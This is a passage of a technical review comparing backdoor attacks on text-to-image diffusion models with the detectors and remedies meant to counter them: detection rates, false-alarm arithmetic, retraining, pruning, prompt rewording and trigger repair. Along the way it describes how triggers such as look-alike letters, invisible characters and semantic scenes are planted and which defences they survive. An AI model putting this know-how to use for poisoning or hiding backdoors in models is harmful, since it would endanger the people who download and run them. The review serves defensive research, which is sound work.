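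Its AUROC was between 97.0% and 99.2% for BadT2I, EvilEdit, MasqLoRA, Rickrolling and the attack from *STEDiff*. For BadT2I, the AUROC was 99.2% when the detector combined traces from attention, picture and noise, but at most 62.9% when it used only one of them.

NDDL worked best in the middle of the denoising process and worst in the first 15 steps, while NaviT2I succeeded with the first step alone. The timing differs because NaviT2I measures a trigger's influence on the denoiser, which is greatest at the start, while NDDL measures departure from the normal path, which takes time to build up.

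NDDL can also locate the trigger by replacing each word with several nearly meaningless ones and checking whether the score drops. It identified every word of the trigger in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of prompts with a whole-sentence trigger.

### What each detector needs

| Detector | Access and data | Work for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | The model's internals; for CDA, also known triggered prompts | One full generation, plus about 0.01 seconds |
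| UFID | Pictures only, and a few clean prompts | Four generations |
| NaviT2I | The model's internals and some clean prompts | About 7 denoising steps |
| BlackMirror | Pictures only, plus a language model and a vision model | Five extra generations and several questions |
| SET | The model's internals and 1,000 clean prompts | About 30 denoising steps, if each factor needs its own run |
| NDDL | The model's internals and some clean prompts | Most or all of one generation |

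Zhai and colleagues timed three of these detectors on the same graphics card. NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt, T2IShield 7.5 and UFID 33. T2IShield's 7.5 seconds include generating the picture, which the user wanted anyway, so the detection itself adds almost no time. NaviT2I adds 1.2 seconds, but it can stop a suspicious prompt before the model generates anything.

Customers of a closed service can use only UFID and BlackMirror. The service itself can use any of the detectors, as can people who run an open model on their own computers. But T2IShield requires the attention maps of the older U-Net design, so it can't be applied to newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5. On that model, NaviT2I's AUROC was 99.9% for whole-prompt Rickrolling and 82.8% for an added attribute, while UFID did no better than guessing.

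### Detection rates in the two papers on structure and meaning

Zhang and colleagues, who designed IBA, and Chen and colleagues, who designed SemBD, each tested T2IShield and UFID on their own attack and on earlier ones. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from Zhang's team and the second from Chen's. Of the two teams, only Chen's tested NaviT2I. The first row shows how often each detector flagged prompts given to an unaltered model.

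| Attack | T2IShield (FTT) | T2IShield (CDA) | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% / 11.4% | 6.3% / 5.4% | 15.4% / 18.7% | 9.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.8% / 96.7% | 93.8% / 68.5% | 86.3% / 85.8% | 99.0% |
| Rickrolling the Artist | 88.8% / 83.7% | 78.8% / 69.9% | 64.3% / 67.5% | 68.6% |
| Personalization | – / 36.4% | – / 27.9% | – / 28.5% | 100% |
| BadT2I | 10.0% / 13.6% | 6.0% / 7.4% | 40.5% / 46.5% | 96.0% |
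| EvilEdit | 4.0% / 35.2% | 1.0% / 10.8% | 4.0% / 37.0% | 22.2% |
| IBA | 3.0% / 4.0% | 0.5% / 0.2% | 0.8% / 25.7% | 83.0% |
| SemBD | – / 25.8% | – / 2.0% | – / 20.1% | 12.0% |

The teams' results agree closely on Rickrolling and BadT2I, apart from a moderate gap for CDA on Rickrolling, and differ most on EvilEdit. Zhang and colleagues' copy of EvilEdit succeeded only 75.8% of the time, and a failed trigger leaves less to detect. But this can't explain why all three detectors flagged its triggered prompts less often than they flagged ordinary prompts on an unaltered model. The prompts probably differed in some other way that affected the detectors.

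NaviT2I flagged 99% of VillanDiffusion's triggered prompts but only 12% of SemBD's, barely above its false-alarm rate. VillanDiffusion's trigger is a single word, and the backdoor has no effect without it. SemBD's trigger is a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, so several words contribute to it and probably none stands out. UFID and CDA did no better against SemBD, and only FTT flagged SemBD's triggered prompts clearly more often than clean ones. When Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with six random starting points, FTT's detection rate ranged from 12% to 36%.

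T2IShield does poorly against SemBD more because of the attack's target than because of its trigger. The usual target is a scene containing several objects. When the researchers used a single object instead, FTT flagged 100% of the triggered prompts and CDA flagged 98%. A trigger defined by meaning can therefore still be detected in the attention maps.

IBA seems to be an easy catch for NaviT2I, at 83%, but this is misleading. Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy on a test set that was half clean and half triggered, where

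$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{detection rate}+(100\%-\text{false-alarm rate})}{2}$$

NaviT2I's accuracy on IBA was 49.5%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 84%. It flagged most prompts, whether or not they contained a trigger. The team's copy of IBA was badly damaged, which may be why even clean prompts looked abnormal. Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their own copy, on which NaviT2I's accuracy was 52.1%.

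For Rickrolling, NaviT2I's detection rate was 68.6% and its accuracy 88.3%. By the same formula, these can't both be right for a single test, because the false-alarm rate would have to be −8%. They must come from different prompts or different copies of the attack, or one of them is a mistake.

### Too normal to be clean

The low rates for IBA could still help a defender, because T2IShield usually scored IBA's triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones. In the tests by Li and colleagues, CDA's AUROC on IBA was 5.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. CDA therefore separated the two groups well but usually gave the higher scores to the clean prompts. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 94.5%, slightly better than SET's.

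A defender wouldn't know when to reverse it, because the same detector scored 99.9% on Rickrolling in the normal direction. But a detector could flag prompts whose scores are unusual in either direction. SET does something like this, since it flags points that fall outside the sphere on any side. Part of the effect may come from the test, though, because IBA's triggered prompts are all short sentences with the same structure. If the clean prompts were more varied, the detector might have responded to that structure rather than the backdoor.

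### Why the scores change from paper to paper

Each of the papers on NaviT2I, SET and NDDL ranks its own method first on average. The table shows how much AUROC differs between the papers for the same detector and attack. The NDDL paper doesn't specify in its results which variant of T2IShield it used, so the table gives the CDA variant for the other two papers.

| Detector and attack | NaviT2I paper | SET paper | NDDL paper |
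|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield on BadT2I | 62.1% | 99.8% | 84.6% |
| T2IShield on EvilEdit | 57.8% | 45.0% | 85.8% |
| UFID on Rickrolling | 72.9% | 37.4% | 61.7% |
| NaviT2I on Rickrolling | 99.9% | 99.9% | 89.1% |
| NaviT2I on EvilEdit | 85.5% | 70.8% | 95.5% |

Reported results for T2IShield against BadT2I range from useless to nearly perfect, depending on the paper. Some of this variation arises because BadT2I has several kinds of target, CDA depends on the backdoors in its training data, and the test prompts came from different collections. A difference of a few points between two detectors is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Separate teams found that T2IShield, UFID and NaviT2I all detect VillanDiffusion more easily than EvilEdit or IBA, so this broader pattern is more reliable.

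None of the three newest detectors was tested on SemBD in its main experiments. Only SET was tested on IBA. The omission of SemBD is most noticeable for NDDL, which appeared two months after the conference that published the attack.

BlackMirror might do well against SemBD. If the prompt describes a cat chasing a butterfly and the image shows an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, the two have no objects in common. BlackMirror would also have no correctly drawn objects to remove from the prompt, so the trigger would still be there in the second stage. The performance of SET and NDDL is harder to predict. SemBD alters the cross-attention weights, as EvilEdit does, and EvilEdit was the hardest to rank of the five attacks SET was tested on. Locating the trigger would be of limited use anyway, because it isn't a single word or phrase.

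### One real alarm in 2,800

In nearly all these tests, about half the prompts contained the trigger. In ordinary use hardly any do, which changes what an alarm means. Let $p$ be the share of prompts with the trigger, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The probability that a flagged prompt really contains the trigger is

$$P(\text{trigger}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

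In the tests by Chen and colleagues, UFID flagged 67.5% of Rickrolling's triggered prompts and 18.65% of prompts on the unaltered model. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, this gives

$$\frac{0.675\times0.0001}{0.675\times0.0001+0.1865\times0.9999}\approx0.00036$$

If a service received a million prompts a day and 100 of them contained the trigger, UFID would flag 67 or 68 of those 100. It would also flag more than 186,000 clean prompts, so only about one flagged prompt in 2,800 would contain the trigger.

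Even this may be optimistic, because the false-alarm rate comes from an unaltered model. UFID was 54.6% accurate on the model with the Rickrolling backdoor, which implies that it flagged about 58% of that model's clean prompts. *BlackMirror* found a similar rate in a small test. The next table repeats the calculation for Rickrolling, using that test's rates for other detectors and adding an imaginary detector that is better than any of them.

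| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 100% | 60% | 6,000 |
| NaviT2I | 94% | 10% | 1,100 |
| BlackMirror | 100% | 4% | 400 |
| Imaginary | 100% | 1% | 100 |

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. For half its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches every trigger must flag no more than one clean prompt in 10,000. No published test is large enough to show that a detector achieves this. A detector that raised no false alarms on 1,000 clean prompts could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.3%. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean prompts with no false alarms.

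The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common the trigger is. If one prompt in 100 contained it, as might happen with a popular phrase, about one in 28 of UFID's alarms would be real. False alarms do less harm if the service responds to them mildly. A service that refused every flagged prompt would turn away almost a fifth of its customers' requests, but one that quietly sent those prompts to a second model from another source would only use some extra computing time.

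### Screening a model instead of a prompt

Someone deciding whether to install a model, however, needs to know whether it contains a backdoor at all. They can't find out by running ordinary prompts through a detector and counting the alarms. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, the backdoor would raise UFID's overall alarm rate from 18.650% to 18.655%. The tester would need about 250 million prompts for that difference to exceed twice its standard error, even if they knew the normal rate exactly.

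In daily use, NaviT2I produces 1,100 alarms for each real one, but a tester who chooses the prompts could use it to identify the trigger almost with certainty. Suppose the tester has a list of 1,000 possible triggers, such as look-alike letters, invisible characters and rare words, and puts each of them into 20 different captions. At the rates in the last table, NaviT2I would flag about 19 of the 20 captions that contain the real trigger. A harmless candidate would get 2 alarms on average, and the chance of it getting 10 or more is about seven in a million. The test would take roughly seven hours on one graphics card.

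This calculation assumes that false alarms for one candidate are independent, which they may not be. A rare emoji could have an unusual effect on a clean model too, and the detector would then flag it in caption after caption. The tester would have to look at the pictures before concluding anything. The method also requires the real trigger to be on the list of candidates, which is realistic for single characters but not for SemBD, whose trigger could be any scene.

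Collecting alarms from daily use can also make them more informative. If a detector that locates triggers keeps flagging the same Cyrillic letter in prompts about unrelated subjects, that is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than any single alarm, because false alarms should point to many different words.

A method that examines a model's weights doesn't need the trigger. The detector from *STEDiff*, for example, looks for the concentrated changes that training a backdoor leaves in certain weights. But when backdoors are rare, most of the models flagged can still be harmless, as with prompts. If a sharing site received 100,000 new files in a month and ten of them contained a backdoor, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 harmless files along with those ten. People could examine 1,000 files more closely, which they couldn't do with 186,000 prompts a day.

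## Whether retraining, pruning or rewording disarms a backdoor

A user who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, so the most practical remedies don't require knowing it. The user can retrain the model on clean data, delete some of its weights, or reword every prompt before the model receives it.

### Retraining on clean data

Many people retrain a downloaded model to adapt it to their own pictures. To see whether this removes a backdoor, Zhai and colleagues took a model with BadT2I's landscape patch and continued training it on ordinary captioned pictures. They measured how much the corner of each triggered picture differed from the patch. After 10,000 steps, compared with the 4,000 it took to plant the backdoor, the mean squared error was only 0.068, so the backdoor still worked.

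Zhang and colleagues later retrained only the text encoder, on captioned photographs from MS-COCO. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded.

| Attack | Location of the backdoor | Before | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | 97.25% | 94.5% | 93.75% |
| IBA | Text encoder | 97.5% | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| VillanDiffusion | Adapter for the denoiser | 99.5% | 96% | 71.25% |
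| EvilEdit | Denoiser | 75.75% | 34.75% | 12.25% |
| BadT2I (object) | Denoiser | 65.5% | 12% | 12% |

Only the encoder changed, yet the backdoors in it survived best. EvilEdit and BadT2I, which place their backdoors elsewhere in the model, mostly stopped working.

A simplified calculation shows why a backdoor can survive in the part that someone retrains. Suppose that a matrix $W$ receives the embedding $x$ of a clean caption, and let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the output $Wx$. One training step of size $\eta$ replaces $W$ with $W-\eta\,g\,x^T$. If $c$ is what the trigger adds to an embedding, the matrix's response to it changes by

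$$\Delta(Wc)=-\eta\,(x\cdot c)\,g$$

Clean captions don't contain the trigger, so the overlap $x\cdot c$ is usually small. The gradient tends to be small too, because a well-made backdoored model already handles clean captions correctly. Training on photo captions therefore does little to correct the model's response to a Cyrillic trigger letter.

A backdoor in the denoiser is built to respond to the embedding that the encoder gives the trigger. If the encoder changes, that embedding shifts, and the denoiser may no longer respond to it. BadT2I is particularly vulnerable to this because its usual trigger, an invisible character, barely alters the embedding. Rickrolling is less sensitive because it gives triggered prompts the embedding of an ordinary sentence, and the denoiser can still draw that sentence if the embedding shifts slightly.

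If this explanation is right, retraining the encoder only disconnects the EvilEdit and BadT2I backdoors, and someone could reactivate them by restoring the original encoder. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

The target probably also matters. Each ordinary picture of a dog strengthens the normal meaning of "dog", which works against a backdoor that swaps dogs for cats but not against one that adds a patch in the corner. VillanDiffusion, whose target is a fixed picture, outlasted both object swaps even though it also depends on the denoiser. The two tests of BadT2I differ in the target and probably in the part retrained, since ordinary fine-tuning changes the denoiser. They can't show which difference mattered more.

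The 12% may be the rate at which the judge wrongly detects the target, rather than evidence of surviving backdoors. BadT2I and EvilEdit ended at almost the same rate, and BadT2I's rate didn't change between 100 and 500 steps. The rate for an unaltered model would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

SemBD, the attack triggered by the meaning of a prompt, also survived retraining. Chen and colleagues retrained their altered model on Pokémon pictures, once by adjusting the full model and once by adding a LoRA adapter, and the attack's success rate stayed above 90%. But Pokémon captions have little in common with a trigger such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, so training on many ordinary pictures of cats and gardens would be a harder test.

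### Deleting weights

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. The defence comes from work on image classifiers, where a backdoor sometimes depends on parts of the network that clean inputs hardly use. Chen and colleagues tried it on SemBD in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Share of weights deleted | Attack success | FID on clean prompts | CLIP similarity on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.8 | 25.3 |
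| 10% | 98% | 27.1 | 24.5 |
| 30% | 97% | 27.3 | 23.2 |
| 40% | 63% | 29.5 | 21.9 |
| 50% | 0% | 47.5 | 17.4 |
| 70% | 0% | 35.5 | 20.6 |
| 90% | 0% | 64.5 | 16.4 |

The backdoor disappeared only when the model had also lost much of its ability to follow ordinary prompts. At 50%, FID had doubled, and the similarity between prompts and images was close to the 15.9 the same team measured for its badly damaged copy of IBA.

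A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's success. They can only judge by picture quality, so they would stop at about 30%, when the backdoor still works almost every time.

The exact figures may not apply to other models. FID was better with 70% of the weights deleted than with 50%, which suggests the results are erratic at these levels. Chen and colleagues don't report retraining the pruned model, which might have restored some of its quality.

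SemBD is probably hard to remove by pruning because it alters matrices that every prompt uses. An attack that concentrates its changes in a few weights might be easier to remove, but the user would have to find those weights.

### Rewording the prompt

Changing the prompt is meant to keep the trigger from reaching the backdoor, which stays in the model. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that does this in three stages. It first replaces look-alike letters with the Latin letters they resemble. It then replaces some words with synonyms or translations, so that "white cat" may become "white gato". Finally, it adds, deletes or swaps letters at random, as in "beautful car".

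On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this defense reduced the success rate from 100% to zero for both Rickrolling and the personalization attack that uses Textual Inversion. Against VillanDiffusion, the rate fell from 99% to 28% for the trigger "latte coffee" and from 100% to 30% for "mignneko".

These changes did not seem to reduce image quality, since FID improved in every test. But the captions all described faces, and a garbled description of a face probably still produces a face. FID also doesn't measure whether each face still matched its caption.

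When Zhang and colleagues let the program change every word, it did much more harm to clean prompts, whose CLIP similarity to their pictures fell from 23.4 to 13.3. IBA still succeeded 35.5% of the time, perhaps because synonyms and misspellings leave the order of nouns and verbs intact. A paraphrase that rearranged the sentence should work better against that trigger.

*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's second method, which uses a language model to rewrite the whole prompt. The new text should have a different meaning but produce a similar picture, so "latte" might become "beige beverage". It should also be slightly longer, with a few unobtrusive details added.

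Replacing words with close synonyms often doesn't disarm a backdoor. In a model that EvilEdit had altered to produce a zebra for "beautiful cat", "pretty neko" (*neko* is Japanese for cat) also produced a zebra. When the trigger was "mb pen", replacing every possible word with a synonym left the attack's success rate at 100%, while PEPPER reduced it to 1%.

The next table gives success rates, as judged by CLIP, without and with PEPPER. The short prompts were of the form "a photo of" plus the trigger, and the long ones were MS-COCO photo captions with the trigger added.

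| Attack and trigger | Short prompts: without / with | Long prompts: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, letter from the Oriya script | 100% / 0% | 50% / 0% |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 100% / 0% | 30% / 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 56% / 0% | 43% / 3% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97% / 100% | 100% / 81% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100% / 32% | 2% / 3% |

PEPPER didn't cause EvilEdit's low success rate on long prompts, because the attack had already failed without it. Chew and colleagues attribute that failure to dilution. Each region of the picture divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens, so with $M$ equally important tokens the trigger gets only $1/M$ of it. However, Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to the same number of tokens, so a longer prompt replaces filler with meaningful words and doesn't increase $M$. The attack probably fails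 because EvilEdit's edit, which is calculated from the trigger phrase alone, fits longer prompts less well.

The trigger "latte coffee" resisted PEPPER, probably because the rewritten prompts still described milky coffee. One, for example, included the phrase "creamy caramel-colored steamed milk beverage".

On long prompts, PEPPER raised FID by about 8 to 10 points. On short prompts, the increase was sometimes larger, and FID rose from 21.6 to 50.4 for the model with the "beautiful cat" backdoor. Chew and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes in style, which is plausible for a prompt like "a photo of a beautiful car" because many different pictures would satisfy it.

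But in some of their examples, rewording loses what the user asked for. A caption about a person lying on a bed was rewritten to describe a wooden workstation, with no person or bed. In another, "a photo of sks" became a photograph of rifles, because SKS is also the name of a rifle. People who personalise a model often use "sks" to stand for their own subject, so someone who had taught the model to draw their dog could get a picture of guns.

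Rewriting a prompt can insert a trigger. PEPPER turned "a photo of beautiful cat" into "a high-quality photograph" of an elegant feline, and "high-quality" is the trigger in some of the MasqLoRA adapters. If a user had loaded one of those adapters, the defence would activate the backdoor.

Triggers based on a prompt's meaning, rather than its exact words, should be the hardest to remove by rewording. SemBD responded to all 100 paraphrases in its designers' test. Any rewording that still describes a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard keeps the trigger, and a rewording that drops that scene won't produce the picture the user wanted.

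Rewording a prompt might avoid triggering the backdoor by leaving out a detail. SemBD activated far less often when a prompt omitted the yard, but a rewriting program without access to the trigger would omit the right detail only by luck. PEPPER's unusual descriptions might also move the embedding far enough away to avoid the backdoor, though this is a guess because PEPPER's tests didn't include SemBD.

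### Repair with a known trigger

Retraining is far more effective when the defender knows the trigger. Zhai and colleagues repeated their BadT2I test with the invisible character added to some of the ordinary captions. The patch soon disappeared when the character was at the beginning, where the attack had put it, but the backdoor weakened only gradually when the character was at random positions.

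The overlap formula fits both results. A caption with the trigger in its original position overlaps heavily with what the backdoor responds to, so each training step corrects the response directly. The overlap is smaller when the trigger is in the middle of a caption, because the preceding words change the character's embedding.

The same approach might work on SemBD. The defender would train the model on ordinary pictures of cats chasing butterflies, with accurate captions. The defender wouldn't need any special text, but would have to know which scene to use.

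T2IShield repairs a backdoored model by editing it instead of retraining it. After locating the trigger, Wang and colleagues make the model treat it as an empty prompt. They tested two existing editing tools on 16 triggers from Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. ReFACT, which edits the text encoder, reduced the average attack success rate from 97% to 1%. UCE, which edits cross-attention, reduced it to 20% and failed completely for "coffee", "kitty" and "mignneko".

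The researchers also compared the repaired pictures with pictures generated from the same prompts without the trigger. The similarity rose from 0.52 to 0.85 with ReFACT but only to 0.53 with UCE, so UCE often replaced the attacker's picture with another wrong one. Wang and colleagues suspect that meaningless tokens are easier to edit in the encoder than in cross-attention.

Even the better tool has a side effect when the trigger is an ordinary word. If "coffee" works like an empty prompt, a user can no longer ask for coffee by name. This improves the similarity score, which compares the result with a picture from a prompt that doesn't mention coffee.

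The repair also depends on finding the trigger first. When Chew and colleagues tested T2IShield on long prompts, the trigger "latte coffee" still worked 95% of the time, and the defence didn't reduce the success of the Textual Inversion attack. If a trigger has several words, finding only some of them may not be enough. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* counts a trigger as recovered only when the detector identifies all its tokens.

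A repair may not be permanent. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that concepts erased from a model, such as Van Gogh's style, can return when someone fine-tunes it on unrelated data. It proposes blocking the weight changes most likely to restore the concept. Erased triggers may return in the same way, so anyone who fine-tunes a repaired model should test the trigger again.

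*Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) notes that TERD and Diff-Cleanse, defences designed for diffusion models that generate images from noise alone, work well on those models but have limited effect on backdoors triggered by text. Its own method makes the model unlearn a text trigger through distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's output.

### Cleaning characters and checking the source

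Replacing suspicious characters takes much less work than rewriting the whole prompt. The first stage of Chew and colleagues' 2024 method uses a table to replace look-alike characters with the upper- and lower-case English letters they resemble. This stops Rickrolling's usual trigger, and deleting the zero-width space stops BadT2I's.

The table of lookalike letters has to include the one the attacker used. Unicode's standard normalisation won't replace a Cyrillic "o" with a Latin one, because Unicode defines them as different letters. A rule could leave Russian prompts intact by replacing a non-Latin letter only when the rest of the word is Latin, but it would miss a Cyrillic "a" used as a word by itself.

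Removing accents would also stop the triggers "õ", "á" and "å", which Wang and colleagues tested, but it would misspell many names. It would not stop triggers made of ordinary letters.

Checking a file's origin can work against any kind of trigger. The user downloads the model from its original publisher and compares the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the publisher lists. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so this check exposes an altered copy distributed under a similar name. The hash must come from the publisher, since an attacker can post the altered file's own hash beside it.

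The check shows only that the file is the one the publisher released, not whether the publisher planted a backdoor or trained on poisoned data. It is also of little use for an adapter by an unknown author, because there is no trusted original to compare it with.

If a customised model is supposed to use CLIP's standard text encoder, a user can replace its encoder with a trusted copy. This removes a Rickrolling or IBA backdoor even if the user doesn't know the trigger. It won't remove a backdoor in the denoiser, and the pictures may get worse if the model's maker had retrained the encoder for a good reason.
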